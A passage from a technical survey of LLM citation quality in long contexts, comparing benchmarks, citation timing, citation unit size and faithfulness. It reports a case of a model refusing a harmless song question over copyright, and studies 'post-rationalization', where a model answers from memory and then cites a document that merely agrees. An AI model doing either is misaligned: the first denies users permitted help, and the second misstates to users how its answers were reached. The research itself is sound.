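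| 10 | 36.7 | 75.3 | 43.1 | 72.0 |
| 20 | 36.1 | 73.7 | 44.4 | 73.0 |

Going from five passages to 20 raised the share of expected answers in the context from 56.8% to 70.3%. ChatGPT-16K's correctness did not improve, and its citation recall fell slightly. GPT-4 improved on both measures, though its correctness rose by only 3.1 points. The researchers ran each test once because of the cost, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

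On the other datasets, the extra passages helped ChatGPT-16K give more correct answers. Its score on QAMPARI rose from 21.1 to 26.4, while its citation recall fell from 20.7 to 19.4. GPT-4's citation recall on ELI5 was 44.0 with 5 passages, 49.5 with 10 and 48.5 with 20.

Twenty passages of 100 words come to only 2,000 words, so ALCE's experiments did not test how well models cite from long documents. Leto and colleagues went up to 100 passages on ASQA, or about 10,000 words. Mistral-7B's citation recall was highest with five passages, at 66.0, then fell to 58.5 with 20 and 31.1 with 100, even though the share of gold passages (those with the right evidence) included in the prompt rose from 33% to 74%. The correctness of its answers fell much less, from a peak of 41.6 with ten passages to 36.1 with 100. Larger models may do better, and researchers have since run ALCE's tasks with up to 128,000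 tokens of context.

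## What happens to inline citations as the context grows

By 2024 many models accepted 128,000 tokens, enough for a whole novel. A user could then give a model a complete document and ask for a cited answer without a search step.

Discussions of this approach tend to combine three separate claims: that retrieval loses parts of a long document, that citations get worse as the context grows, and that having to cite makes answers worse. Each needs its own evidence, because any one could be true without the others.

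### What retrieval leaves out

In the introduction to LongCite, Zhang and colleagues discuss WebGPT, GopherCite, RARR and ALCE. They argue that searching before answering often makes the answer worse because the model sees only part of the text. They also say that adding citations after the answer is written keeps users waiting, and that citations in this earlier work usually point to whole web pages or coarse chunks, so readers still have to search for the evidence.

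RARR starts searching only after another model has finished the text, so it can't fairly be criticized for missing context. The complaint about waiting does apply, because each revision takes many model calls. ALCE's systems search before they write, but their collections are far larger than any context window, so they have to leave something out. The argument is strongest when the user already has the document and it fits in the window.

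Zhang and colleagues object to searching before the answer exists, but they do search afterwards. To produce training examples, their pipeline has a model answer from the full document and then retrieves chunks that match the answer.

Retrieval does leave things out, as ALCE showed by counting the expected answers in the top passages. For single long documents, *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which shares three of ALCE's four authors, provides some indirect evidence. It tested 59 models on seven kinds of task at lengths from 8K to 128K tokens. For questions about novels and film scripts, it cut off the end of the document to fit each length. Between 8K and 128K tokens, GPT-4o's score rose from 41.8 to 59.3, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 35.5 to 59.6.

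Cutting off the end is much cruder than retrieval, which is designed to keep the relevant parts, so these gains probably overstate what retrieval would lose. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 11 tasks with contexts of up to 48K tokens, provides a more direct test. Adding a retrieval step slightly lowered the quality of the answers, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. But it also made the citations of open models much better, and for those models, having citations that a reader could use was worth the loss of context.

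### From 8K to 128K tokens

HELMET's citation task uses ASQA and QAMPARI from ALCE, with 100 questions from each. The prompt contains two worked examples and as many of the top retrieved passages as will fit. Even the shortest version holds more text than ALCE's longest prompt, and the 128K version fits several hundred passages.

The table compares this task with two easier types of task. In the recall tasks, the model must find facts planted in a long text or look up keys in a long list. In the factual tasks, it must give a short answer found in a passage that is mixed in with distractors, which here are search results that lack the answer. Each cell gives the score at 8K and then at 128K.

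| Model | Recall | Short factual answers | Cited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 → 99.9 | 73.9 → 70.2 | 45.4 → 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.5 → 91.0 | 73.6 → 71.1 | 47.2 → 43.6 |
| GPT-4 | 99.5 → 73.5 | 75.1 → 64.7 | 44.0 → 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 100.0 → 97.8 | 72.2 → 62.0 | 41.9 → 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 → 90.7 | 74.0 → 56.2 | 44.3 → 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 → 95.2 | 70.8 → 59.5 | 36.3 → 2.9 |
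| ProLong | 99.4 → 98.8 | 67.4 → 63.2 | 34.6 → 1.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 99.9 → 14.6 | 67.8 → 40.0 | 32.7 → 0.5 |

A score in the forties is good here, since the highest score for any model at any length was 49.4. Most models did worse with longer contexts, even though the extra passages should make the questions easier to answer by including more of the expected answers.

The drop in scores at 128K tokens doesn't split neatly between open and closed models. Yen and colleagues write that open models "completely collapse" at that length while GPT-4o stays fairly stable, but in their figures GPT-4, a closed model, collapsed too, and the open Qwen2.5-14B-1M scored higher than the closed GPT-4o-mini (27.1 against 24.3). Training on long texts doesn't guarantee a good result either. ProLong was trained on texts of up to 512K tokens and still fell to 1.4.

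The decline can also come late and suddenly. Llama 3.1 70B scored 40.1 at 32K, 29.8 at 64K and 7.5 at 128K, so testing it only at 32K would not have revealed the drop.

Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro already held their scores at 128K, so a longer context doesn't necessarily lower them.

### What a score of 2.9 can and cannot mean

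HELMET's score averages the correctness of the answer with the quality of its citations, so a fall could come from either. But none of the parts can be negative, so a very low average means that every part is low. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.9, so its correctness was at most 8.7 if correctness makes up a third of the average, alongside citation recall and precision, or 5.8 if it makes up half. In ALCE's experiments, ChatGPT with five passages averaged 30.6 for correctness on the same two datasets.

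At 128K, then, Llama 3.1 8B had more or less stopped giving correct answers on this task, so bad citations alone don't explain its result. Its score of 10.9 at 32K is more ambiguous, since a model that answered as well as ChatGPT and never produced a valid citation could score about the same.

The failure seems to have something to do with the citation task itself, not with long inputs or long outputs in general, because the same models could still write coherently at this length. HELMET's summarization tasks give no points for incoherent text, and GPT-4's score on them rose from 28.2 at 8K to 33.0 at 128K, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 21.3 to 27.0. The citation scores alone can't rule out incoherent writing. Yen and colleagues left out ALCE's fluency measure, partly because the other scores are already close to zero when a model's text isn't fluent.

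Yen and colleagues conclude that answering correctly and citing correctly are distinct abilities, because the two didn't correlate strongly across 35 models at 128K tokens. I would expect a weak correlation even if the two abilities were the same, since so many models scored close to zero.

Leto and colleagues' test of Mistral-7B with up to 100 passages is still the clearest evidence that citation quality falls more than answer quality as the context grows, though it covered only one small model.

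### Good answers with poor citations

Two other benchmarks also score answers and citations separately, though they mainly compare models rather than lengths.

Zhang and colleagues built LongBench-Cite from 1,000 existing questions about English and Chinese documents. In the prompt, they numbered every sentence of the document, included one worked example, and asked the model to answer and cite sentences in a single pass. Five of the six datasets have moderately long documents, averaging between about 4,600 and 15,800 words (or characters, for Chinese). The documents for the 50 user queries in LongBench-Chat are much longer, averaging about 35,600.

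The table covers the seven tested models that had no special training in citation. GPT-4o judged both the citations and the answers, and the last two columns give its ratings of the answers.

| Model | Citation F1 | Tokens per cited snippet | Correctness without citing | Correctness with citing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 | 78.2 | 69.4 |
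| GLM-4 | 65.4 | 169 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| Mistral Large | 51.5 | 132 | 76.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.4 | 174 | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.2 | 96 | 70.8 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 100 | 60.2 | 52.1 |

Mistral Large answered almost as well as GPT-4o when neither had to cite, but its citation F1 was 14 points lower. GLM-4-9B answered better than Llama 3.1 70B but cited much worse. GPT-4o's citations were also less precise than they look, because its average snippet was about six sentences long when it could have cited single sentences.

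Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in L-CiteEval. Across 11 models, open and closed models gave answers of similar quality, but the open ones were far behind on citations. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that open models tend to answer from what they learned in training instead of from the context. Bad citations alone can't establish that, because a model might read the right passage and cite the wrong one.

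The two benchmarks give very different citation scores for the same model. On questions about a single document, GPT-4o's citation F1 was 80.6 in LongBench-Cite and 33.5 in L-CiteEval. L-CiteEval's longer contexts may explain only part of the gap, because the benchmark also uses different questions, makes models cite fixed chunks instead of sentences, and scores citations with a small entailment model instead of GPT-4o.

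### What citing costs the answer

In LongBench-Cite, GPT-4o kept 88% of its correctness when it had to cite, averaged over the datasets. The other six models kept between 86% and 99%. Across the seven models and five groups of questions, correctness fell in 29 of 35 cases and rose in six. The largest rise was Claude 3 Sonnet's on HotpotQA, from 75.3 to 81.3. Zhang and colleagues' claim that citing in this way "always leads to correctness degradation" is therefore slightly too strong.

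All seven models lost correctness on LongBench-Chat and on GovReport, where the task is to summarize a government report. GPT-4o dropped the most on GovReport, from 61.3 to 46.0.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of correctness to the models' training, which rarely includes answers with inline citations. Their own models, which they trained on cited answers, did not become less correct when they cited, so the loss isn't inherent in citing.

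But for the untrained models, the citing condition adds more than a request for citations. It also numbers every sentence in the document and includes a worked example in the prompt, either of which could affect the answer. A fairer control would keep the numbered text and ask for an answer without citations.

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) describe FullCite, a method in which the model follows each claim with a document's identifier and an exact quotation from it. They tested it with Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, asking for citations raised the score for short factual answers from 36.7 to 42.2 and for lists from 30.7 to 41.8. On ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields, the scores for lists and summaries barely changed.

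These gains are hard to trust. The scores measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, and a prompt that makes the model quote its sources could raise that overlap without making the answer more accurate. The condition without citations also looks faulty, because it scored 38.6 on BioASQ's yes/no questions, lower than random guessing normally would.

Taken together, the results support a modest cost for models that nobody has trained to cite, with summaries of long documents hit hardest.

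### Why citations fail in long contexts

Some models can no longer find things in a context this long. Mistral Nemo's recall score fell from 99.9 to 14.6 between 8K and 128K, and a model that can't find a passage can't cite it. Tang and colleagues also report a correlation between how models generate citations and the activity of their retrieval heads, the parts of the attention mechanism that pick out information from the context. This suggests that citing depends partly on finding text. It can't depend only on finding text, because Llama 3.1 8B and ProLong still had recall scores above 95 when their citation scores were close to zero.

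Leto and colleagues' experiment on Natural Questions showed that distractors harm citations, at least in short contexts. In HELMET, longer contexts also contain more distractors, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of distractors.

L-CiteEval includes a version designed to isolate the effect of length. It pads the contexts of the same questions to 8K, 16K and 32K tokens with text from other examples, leaving out any text that shares more than a few names with the question and its source. Models should be much less likely to cite this padding than HELMET's extra passages, which a search engine chose because they resembled the question. Running the same models on both kinds of context would show how much of the decline comes from distraction.

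Citation format is the best-documented cause. Yen and colleagues read Claude 3.5 Sonnet's outputs to find out why it scored lower than other closed models, and found that it often answered the question without citation markers. For example, it gave the correct release date for the second part of *Breaking Dawn* but cited nothing. When asked who sang "Too Late to Turn Back Now", it produced a promise not to reproduce copyrighted material instead of an answer. Its score fell from 34.8 at 8K tokens to 18.7 at 128K, but the examples don't show whether it left out more markers as the context grew.

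Zhang and colleagues likewise found that open models often wrote citations in the wrong format, or gave none because they found no evidence for a statement. In an extreme case, GLM-4-9B's summaries of government reports kept 96% of their correctness but had a citation F1 of only 6.3, compared with 52.0 on questions about single documents.

FullCite offers an experimental test, because one version forces the model to use the right format. At each step, the program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document identifier or a quotation, and blocks any token that would break the format. Inside a quotation, the model can only continue with words that come next in the document. For Qwen3-8B on ASQA, this raised the match between the quotations and the annotated evidence from 12.8 to 55.1. The match improved in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but fell for Gemma on BioASQ.

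So format errors account for a good deal of the failure, though this test used only a few documents per question. But on ASQA, the systems that checked the format still failed about 40% of the time after several retries, and then returned a message that they couldn't answer from the documents instead of an answer.

**Linking a claim to the right place** is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker. In another HELMET task, the model must list the ten most relevant passages by identifier. GPT-4's score on this task fell from 87.8 at 8K to 9.6 at 128K, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 67.0 to 14.0. Both models' citation scores also fell sharply, and both tasks involve keeping track of many labelled passages. But ranking also requires comparing the passages, and GPT-4o's ranking score fell from 86.9 to 50.0 while its citation score held steady.

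Yeginbergen and colleagues argue that models are better at choosing the right document than the right part of it. With a plain prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 on BioASQ for choosing documents and 6.2 for quoting the annotated evidence. The second score probably overstates the problem, because a quotation can support a claim without being the one the annotators picked, and GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, gave the quotations high marks for support.

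Citing may also be harder when the evidence is scattered across documents. All seven models in LongBench-Cite had a lower citation F1 on HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several documents, than on questions about a single document. GPT-4o scored 53.4 on HotpotQA and 80.6 on the single-document questions. HotpotQA's longer contexts could explain some of the difference, but GPT-4o scored 79.8 on summarizing GovReport documents, which are about as long as the HotpotQA contexts. A summary also draws on many parts of a document, but each sentence may need only one of them. A single statement that needs two sources may be harder to cite, though no experiment here isolates that factor.

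### Does position matter?

Yeginbergen and colleagues also found that 81.8% of the citations on BioASQ went to the first two of the five documents in the context, compared with the 40% expected from an even spread. They connect this with the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make poor use of information in the middle of a long input. But the last three documents together received only 18.2% of the citations, so this looks more like a bias toward the beginning than a specific weakness in the middle.

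Citing the earlier documents more often may not be a fault. The dataset's annotators marked all five documents as relevant, and a short answer may need only one or two of them, so citing the first suitable document is not an error. Shuffling the documents would show whether the citations depend on the documents' order or their content.

Yen and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in longer contexts. They placed a fact or an answer at six depths in contexts of up to 128K tokens, and models generally did best when it was near the end. In long inputs, some models did better when it was in the middle than at the beginning. These experiments tested recall and question answering, not citation. LAB, a benchmark for attributing answers to passages in long documents, found no general dip in the middle for citations.

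## When to attach citations and how much text each should cover

In most of the long-context tests, the model wrote its citations as part of the answer. Developers can instead add citations in a separate step, and they can choose whether a citation points to a sentence, a paragraph or something longer. The best timing depends mostly on the model. The best size is harder to determine because larger units score better on the usual measures, but readers may not prefer them.

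### Five ways to cite from one document

When a system searches a large collection, a bad citation may come from the search engine rather than the model. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) avoids this problem with the LAB benchmark, whose documents can fit in the context window. Two of its six tasks ask questions about scientific papers (QASPER) and Wikipedia pages (Natural Questions). In the others, the model judges a treatment's effect from a clinical report (Evidence Inference), checks a claim against a web page (Wice) or a contract (ContractNLI), or summarizes a government report (GovReport). Average document length ranges from 1,300 to 8,500 words across the tasks.

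LAB compares citing while writing ("citation" in the table), post-hoc attribution, and retrieving a few passages first ("retrieve-then-read"). In its post-hoc version, the model answers from the document, not from memory. LAB also tests the first two methods on documents that a retriever has cut to ten segments. The table gives the average evidence score over the six tasks. On three tasks, the score is based on how well the cited passages match ones that people had marked. On the other three, an entailment model judges whether the cited passages support the answer.

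| Model | Citation | Post-hoc | Retrieve-then-read | Citation, shortened | Post-hoc, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 47.2 | 44.0 | 57.0 | 45.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL (fine-tuned) | 68.3 | 57.2 | 54.8 | 67.5 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 46.2 | 44.5 | 32.0 | 47.2 |
| Longchat-7B | 10.5 | 40.5 | 36.3 | 17.2 | 39.2 |

Citing while writing was best for the top three models and worst for the other two. Post-hoc scores varied much less between models, because a retriever finds the evidence whichever model wrote the answer. When citing while writing, the model has to follow the citation instructions and pick the right passages itself. Buchmann and colleagues attribute the small models' failure to weak instruction following. Flan-T5-XL's results support this explanation. With about 3 billion parameters, it is smaller than Mistral-7B and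 Longchat-7B, but after 1,000 steps of training it cited better than GPT-4.

Much of the advantage of citing while writing comes from one task, Evidence Inference, on which GPT-4 scored 64 that way and 24 with post-hoc retrieval. The retriever always returned two paragraphs on this task, but the annotators usually marked only one, and on those items even a perfect retriever could score only about 67. Without this task, GPT-4's advantage from citing while writing falls from 13 points to eight, and GPT-3.5 scores slightly higher with post-hoc retrieval (53.6 against 52.8).

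On GovReport, post-hoc retrieval scored higher for every model, though for GPT-4 the margin was a single point (63 against 62) on 100 reports. Sentences in a summary repeat much of the report's wording, so a retriever can easily find where they came from. Mistral-7B scored 63 with post-hoc retrieval and 0 without it. Its summaries matched the reference summaries equally well in both conditions, so it could still summarize when it failed to cite.

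In LAB, when GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL cited evidence as they answered, answer quality was at most half a point lower on average than with post-hoc retrieval. The losses in LongBench-Cite were larger, perhaps because most of LAB's answers are only a few words long. All of LAB's results come from single runs.

### Document length and evidence position

Evidence scores in LAB mostly fell as documents got longer, but only slightly. When models cited while writing, the correlation between evidence quality and document length ranged from −0.24 to 0.15, depending on the model and task. Correlations were similar for post-hoc retrieval, so the decline isn't specific to models that cite as they write. LAB cut off its input at 16,000 tokens, well short of the 128,000 at which many models' citation scores collapsed.

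Shortening the document helped GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Longchat-7B cite, but slightly lowered the citation scores of GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL. It also made most models' answers worse. Buchmann and colleagues suggest that cutting a coherent document removes connections the model needs, which would matter less for a set of unrelated search results.

GovReport was the only task where the models' citations favoured one part of the document, which was the beginning. For that task, though, a word-matching retriever rather than people had chosen the "correct" paragraphs. The answers themselves tended to get worse when the evidence came late in the document, although many of these correlations were not statistically significant.

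### Right answers with missing evidence

Buchmann and colleagues also read the 50 GPT-3.5 answers on QASPER with the lowest support scores. The answers were often correct, but in 46 cases the cited evidence was insufficient. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) introduces a benchmark, CiteControl, to study such cases. The documents that contain the evidence are known in advance, and the main score counts only questions that the model answered correctly.

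Their example question is when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A reader needs both to check the answer. A retriever that searches with the question and answer should easily find the document containing the date, but nothing in the answer directs the search to Kinshasa.

The table shows the percentage of the necessary documents that each of some of the 18 tested models cited. The last row is for a dense retriever that received the question and the correct answer.

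| | One document, answer stated directly | MuSiQue, 2–4 documents | NeoQA, several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| Dense retriever | 99.4 | 70.4 | 68.0 |

The retriever beat Llama 3.1 8B when the evidence was spread over several documents, while GPT-5.2 beat the retriever by a wide margin. The rows don't cover exactly the same questions, since each model's score excludes questions it got wrong, but GPT-5.2 stays ahead even when all questions are included (80.2 and 92.8).

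The methods also fail on different questions, so combining them helps. Buchmann and Gurevych combined a model's own citations with a retriever's scores and the model's attention values (the weights it gives to each part of its input), and found a relative improvement of at least 5%, averaged over all the datasets.

### A study that favours citing afterwards

Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses, mainly because it finds more of the expected sources. They tested four kinds of method for each timing, and the table compares the most elaborate one for each. Correctness in the table is citation F1, scored against a reference list of citations.

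| Dataset | While writing: coverage | While writing: correctness | Afterwards: coverage | Afterwards: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37.2 | 20.5 | 74.8 | 42.2 |
| LongBench-Cite | 65.2 | 12.1 | 78.2 | 11.5 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97.0 | 27.2 | 98.9 | 25.9 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 27.2 | 93.7 | 74.4 | 76.6 |

Adding citations after writing always gave higher coverage, but its correctness was clearly better only on ALCE and was much worse on FEVER. The method that cited while writing made no wrong citations on FEVER, so Saxena and colleagues recommend citing while writing when precision matters most.

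This result is compatible with LAB's. Nearly all the methods ran on Llama 3.1 8B, and LAB also found that small models without special training did better with post-hoc retrieval. Scoring against a reference list also marks a citation wrong if it isn't listed, even if the source supports the claim, whereas LAB checked support directly on half its tasks.

Some of the numbers are also hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same way, as the share of reference citations that appear in the output, but on ALCE the best post-hoc method with retrieval scored 74.8 for one and 31.8 for the other. A plain prompt for post-hoc citation, with no retrieval, scored 88.1 for correctness on ALCE, more than twice the score of any method with retrieval, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that retrieval matters most.

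The human check is easier to compare with other work. Two library staff judged 100 outputs for each method and dataset and found that the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of the post-hoc outputs and 69% of the others. This is reasonable evidence for using post-hoc citation with a small model, but it doesn't establish what is best for a model like GPT-5.2.

### Choosing the sources before writing

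A system can also choose its citations before it writes the answer. *CAGE* (2026) describes a method that maps each point the answer will make to the documents that support it, then writes the answer from that map. If no point has support, the system declines to answer.

Without a map, each claim could cite any non-empty subset of the documents. For *n* documents and *m* claims, the number of possible assignments is

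```
(2^n − 1)^m
```

If each of four claims cites at least one of five documents, there are 31⁴, or 923,521, possible combinations of citations. Mapping documents to claims before writing leaves only one, but the system still has to choose correctly when it builds the map. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) makes a similar distinction between models that cite while writing, which can overlook a relevant source, and systems that select sources first, which can lose it during selection.

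### Correcting citations after writing

Another approach lets the model cite as it writes and then repairs the citations. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *CiteFix*, developed this for a question-answering product at Amazon. They had found that when one of their models cited a document that didn't support its claim, another retrieved document did about 80% of the time. For three other models the figure ranged from 67% to 91%. In such cases only the citation has to change, whereas RARR edits the text itself.

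CiteFix works in four steps:

1. It splits the answer at the citation markers, so that each piece is a claim with its citations.
2. It counts the citations attached to the claim.
3. It scores every retrieved document for similarity to the claim.
4. It replaces the old citations with the same number of top-scoring documents.

The simplest version measures similarity by counting shared words. A better one gives this count a weight of 0.8 and the document's relevance to the user's question a weight of 0.2. Another uses a small model trained to compare words by their meaning in context.

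People who knew the subject graded answers to 50 questions. An answer passed only if it did well on relevance, support and completeness and had at most one invented fact. For the main model, the last two versions raised the pass rate by about 15% in relative terms, which is fewer than seven extra passes. Asking a language model to pick the right document helped much less (1.9%) and took about 1.6 seconds per claim, versus 0.015 seconds for the weighted word count.

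Correcting citations with the weighted word count lowered the pass rate by about 9% for one of the four models, which already cited well. Correcting with the trained model left that rate unchanged. CiteFix never adds or removes citations, so it still cites the most similar document for an invented claim, as ALCE's POSTCITE does, and a claim that needs two sources but cites one will still have only one.

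One version of FullCite, the system that makes a model quote its evidence, repairs the quotation instead of the document number. It replaces a slightly wrong quotation with the closest passage in the cited document. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that on ASQA, this version raised the match with the annotated evidence from 12.8 to 61.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 12.4 to 41.8 for Gemma 3 12B. On BioASQ, the match rose from 6.2 to 24.2 for Qwen3-8B but fell from 28.8 to 20.9 for Gemma.

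### How large a unit to cite

Citation granularity, the size of the unit a citation points to, is a separate choice from when to attach the citation. LongBench-Cite has models cite sentences, on the theory that a short citation is easier to check. Wang and colleagues tested whether citing sentences makes the citations worse.

The experiment used 585 English questions from LongBench-Cite, with each document divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The model always received the whole document, so only the numbering changed. It included Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion.

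A citation to a large block covers more text, which could improve the score by itself. To allow for this, the researchers grouped statements by the total number of sentences cited and compared block sizes only within each group. For example, four citations to 4-sentence blocks count the same as eight citations to 2-sentence blocks. The results for Llama-70B were:

| Sentences cited per statement | Smallest block compared | Citation F1 | Best block | Citation F1 |
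|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 sentence | 0.506 | 2 sentences | 0.588 |
| 4–7 | 1 | 0.507 | 4 | 0.687 |
| 8–15 | 1 | 0.372 | 8 | 0.667 |
| 16–31 | 2 | 0.398 | 4 | 0.677 |
| 32–63 | 4 | 0.495 | 32 | 0.688 |

In all 16 comparisons across the four models, the best block was larger than the smallest available, and in 12 it contained four or eight sentences. This consistent direction is more convincing than any single gain. For example, for statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the 95% intervals around Llama-70B's two scores overlap (0.220 to 0.614, and 0.543 to 0.819).

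Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a question whose answer involves a man called Alberic III. One sentence in the document names him, and a nearby sentence gives the relationship that the answer depends on. The model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with the name. If the other sentence refers to him as "he", it can't support the claim alone either. A single citation to a block of several sentences can cover both the name and the relationship.

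The best block size also depended on the task. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-70B did best with 4-sentence blocks on HotpotQA, where the evidence is separate facts, and with 16-sentence blocks on GovReport, where the evidence forms long continuous passages.

Block size can change which model scores highest. In the same group, Llama-8B scored 0.536 with 2-sentence blocks, ahead of Llama-70B at 0.398 and GPT-OSS-120B at 0.393. With 4-sentence blocks, both larger models scored higher than Llama-8B. Answer correctness changed by only −2.3% to +4.4% when each model switched from single sentences to its best block size.

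### How much of the gain is real

Part of the improvement comes from LongCite's lenient precision rule, which gives a partly relevant block full credit. Suppose a model cites eight neighbouring sentences, three of which are relevant and together fully support the statement. Cited separately, the eight sentences have a precision of 3/8 and an F1 of 0.55, but cited as one block they score 1 on both.

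Wang and colleagues reply that recall doesn't have this bias, because the judge reads all the cited text together. In 15 of 16 comparisons, recall was highest at a block size smaller than the largest one tested. This is good evidence that very large blocks hurt, but it doesn't show how much of the gain from small to medium blocks would remain under a stricter precision rule.

Grouping statements by the amount of text they cite may also compare ordinary claims with unusually difficult ones. A statement can enter the 8–15 sentence group by citing one 8-sentence block, but when the citations are to single sentences it has to cite at least eight, which a model will probably do only for a complicated claim. Llama-70B had 1,077 statements in that group with 8-sentence blocks and 339 with single sentences.

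The researchers also chose each "best" block size after seeing the scores. To test whether a developer could choose it in advance, they picked the best size for each dataset using half the questions and applied it to the other half. Citation F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences, about three-quarters of the gain from choosing with hindsight. This test avoids the problem with grouping, but the lenient precision rule still applies, and the developer would have to know what kind of task each question belongs to.

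Unit size also matters for automatic matching. In *LMLineage*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) traced sentences written by AI agents back to the user's prompt, a web page or the model's own knowledge. Comparing each sentence with every line of the input identified the right kind of source 50% of the time on average. A web page with thousands of lines has far more chances of a coincidental match than a prompt with three. Comparing each sentence with only the best-matching passage from each document raised the average to 73%. The test used only ten Chinese questions.

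### What readers need

The main objection to larger blocks is that they are harder for people to check. According to *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2025), an earlier user study by Slobodkin and colleagues found that sentences were the most efficient unit for checking an answer by hand. The F1 scores do not measure this benefit.

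The objection depends on the model citing one well-chosen sentence, and Wang and colleagues answer that models often don't. In the 8–15 group, models using single sentences cited about nine per statement, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant, so most of the scattered sentences a reader had to look up would not help. But this group is a minority, since 1,253 of the 1,971 Llama-70B statements that cited between 2 and 15 single sentences cited only two or three. The main analysis also leaves out statements that cite exactly one sentence, which are the ones the argument for short citations is about, because no larger block can match them in length.

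While labelling citations for the study, the researchers noticed that they often had to read beyond a one- or two-sentence citation to judge a claim. When a citation had 16 or more sentences, they had to work to find the relevant part. They did not measure checking time, and they treat the trade-off between short and long citations as an open question.

### Serving the model and the reader

One solution is to cite a paragraph and highlight the sentence that matters. The paragraph is long enough to hold a complete piece of evidence, and the reader knows where to look but can still see the surrounding text. A separate, small model can do the highlighting. Radevski and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to find the supporting sentences for a finished answer. On HotpotQA it had an F1 of 78.2, compared with 52.5 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that was not trained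 for the task.

They then asked 12 people to judge whether answers were correct, with the source text in front of them:

| Highlighting | Average time | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
| Untrained 1B model | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |
| Trained 1B model | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |

Good highlights saved people time, but poor ones made them less accurate than they were with no highlights. With so few participants, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

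A reader may also want to check only part of a sentence. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets the reader select any words in the answer and returns the matching words in the sources. In the paper's example, an answer about labelling genetically modified food includes the words "They deserve to know what they are eating". The system first replaces "they" with "consumers" so that the selection makes sense alone, then looks for source text that supports the rewritten claim.

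Citing short extracts instead of full articles greatly reduces how much people have to read. For summaries of several news articles, the text to check fell from about 1,680 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the". But the extracts often left out necessary evidence. In a manual check of 20 examples, the full articles supported 91.5% of the selected facts and the extracts only 39.0%. For long answers to questions, the figures were 90.9% and 59.5%. In one case, the system found support for the "issues" raised at a confirmation hearing but not for the hearing being for the Supreme Court.

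As with Alberic III, the detail that identifies the subject is often outside the words that state the fact. Starting from short citations makes this problem worse. Hirsch and colleagues also tried a method that selects short source extracts before writing a summary. By an automatic measure, those extracts supported 58.0% of the rewritten facts, compared with 74.8% when the model cited whole documents. A system that starts with a long citation and narrows it down can still show the reader the surrounding paragraph when the extract isn't enough.

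## Whether the model used the source it cites

Suppose a doctor asks a medical AI assistant whether two drugs interact. The model recalls the answer from its training, then cites a retrieved document that happens to confirm it. The document supports the claim, so the citation would pass ALCE's tests. But the citation is not faithful, because the model didn't use the document to reach the claim. The example is from *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), which looks inside a model for the causes of its citations.

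Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, define a citation as faithful if the document is among those the model retrieved, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on the claim. When a model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees, they call this post-rationalization.

An entailment score cannot show whether a model used the source it cites, because the scorer's input contains nothing about how the model reached the claim. If a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that contains this fact, the score is the same whether the model took the fact from the page or from its training data. A more accurate entailment model would have the same problem.

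Faithfulness matters most to people who have to predict what a model will do with other inputs. A reader who only wants to check that Berlin is the capital of Germany needs a page that supports the claim. A company that runs an assistant on its own price list also needs the model to use that list, because the answers have to change when the prices do. A model that had memorized the old prices could have cited the old list correctly every time, so its past citations wouldn't reveal the problem.

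### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Adding irrelevant text should not change what a faithful model cites if its answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it five Wikipedia passages for each question from Natural Questions. They then took a phrase the model had cited, typically about four tokens long, added it to another document and asked the question again.

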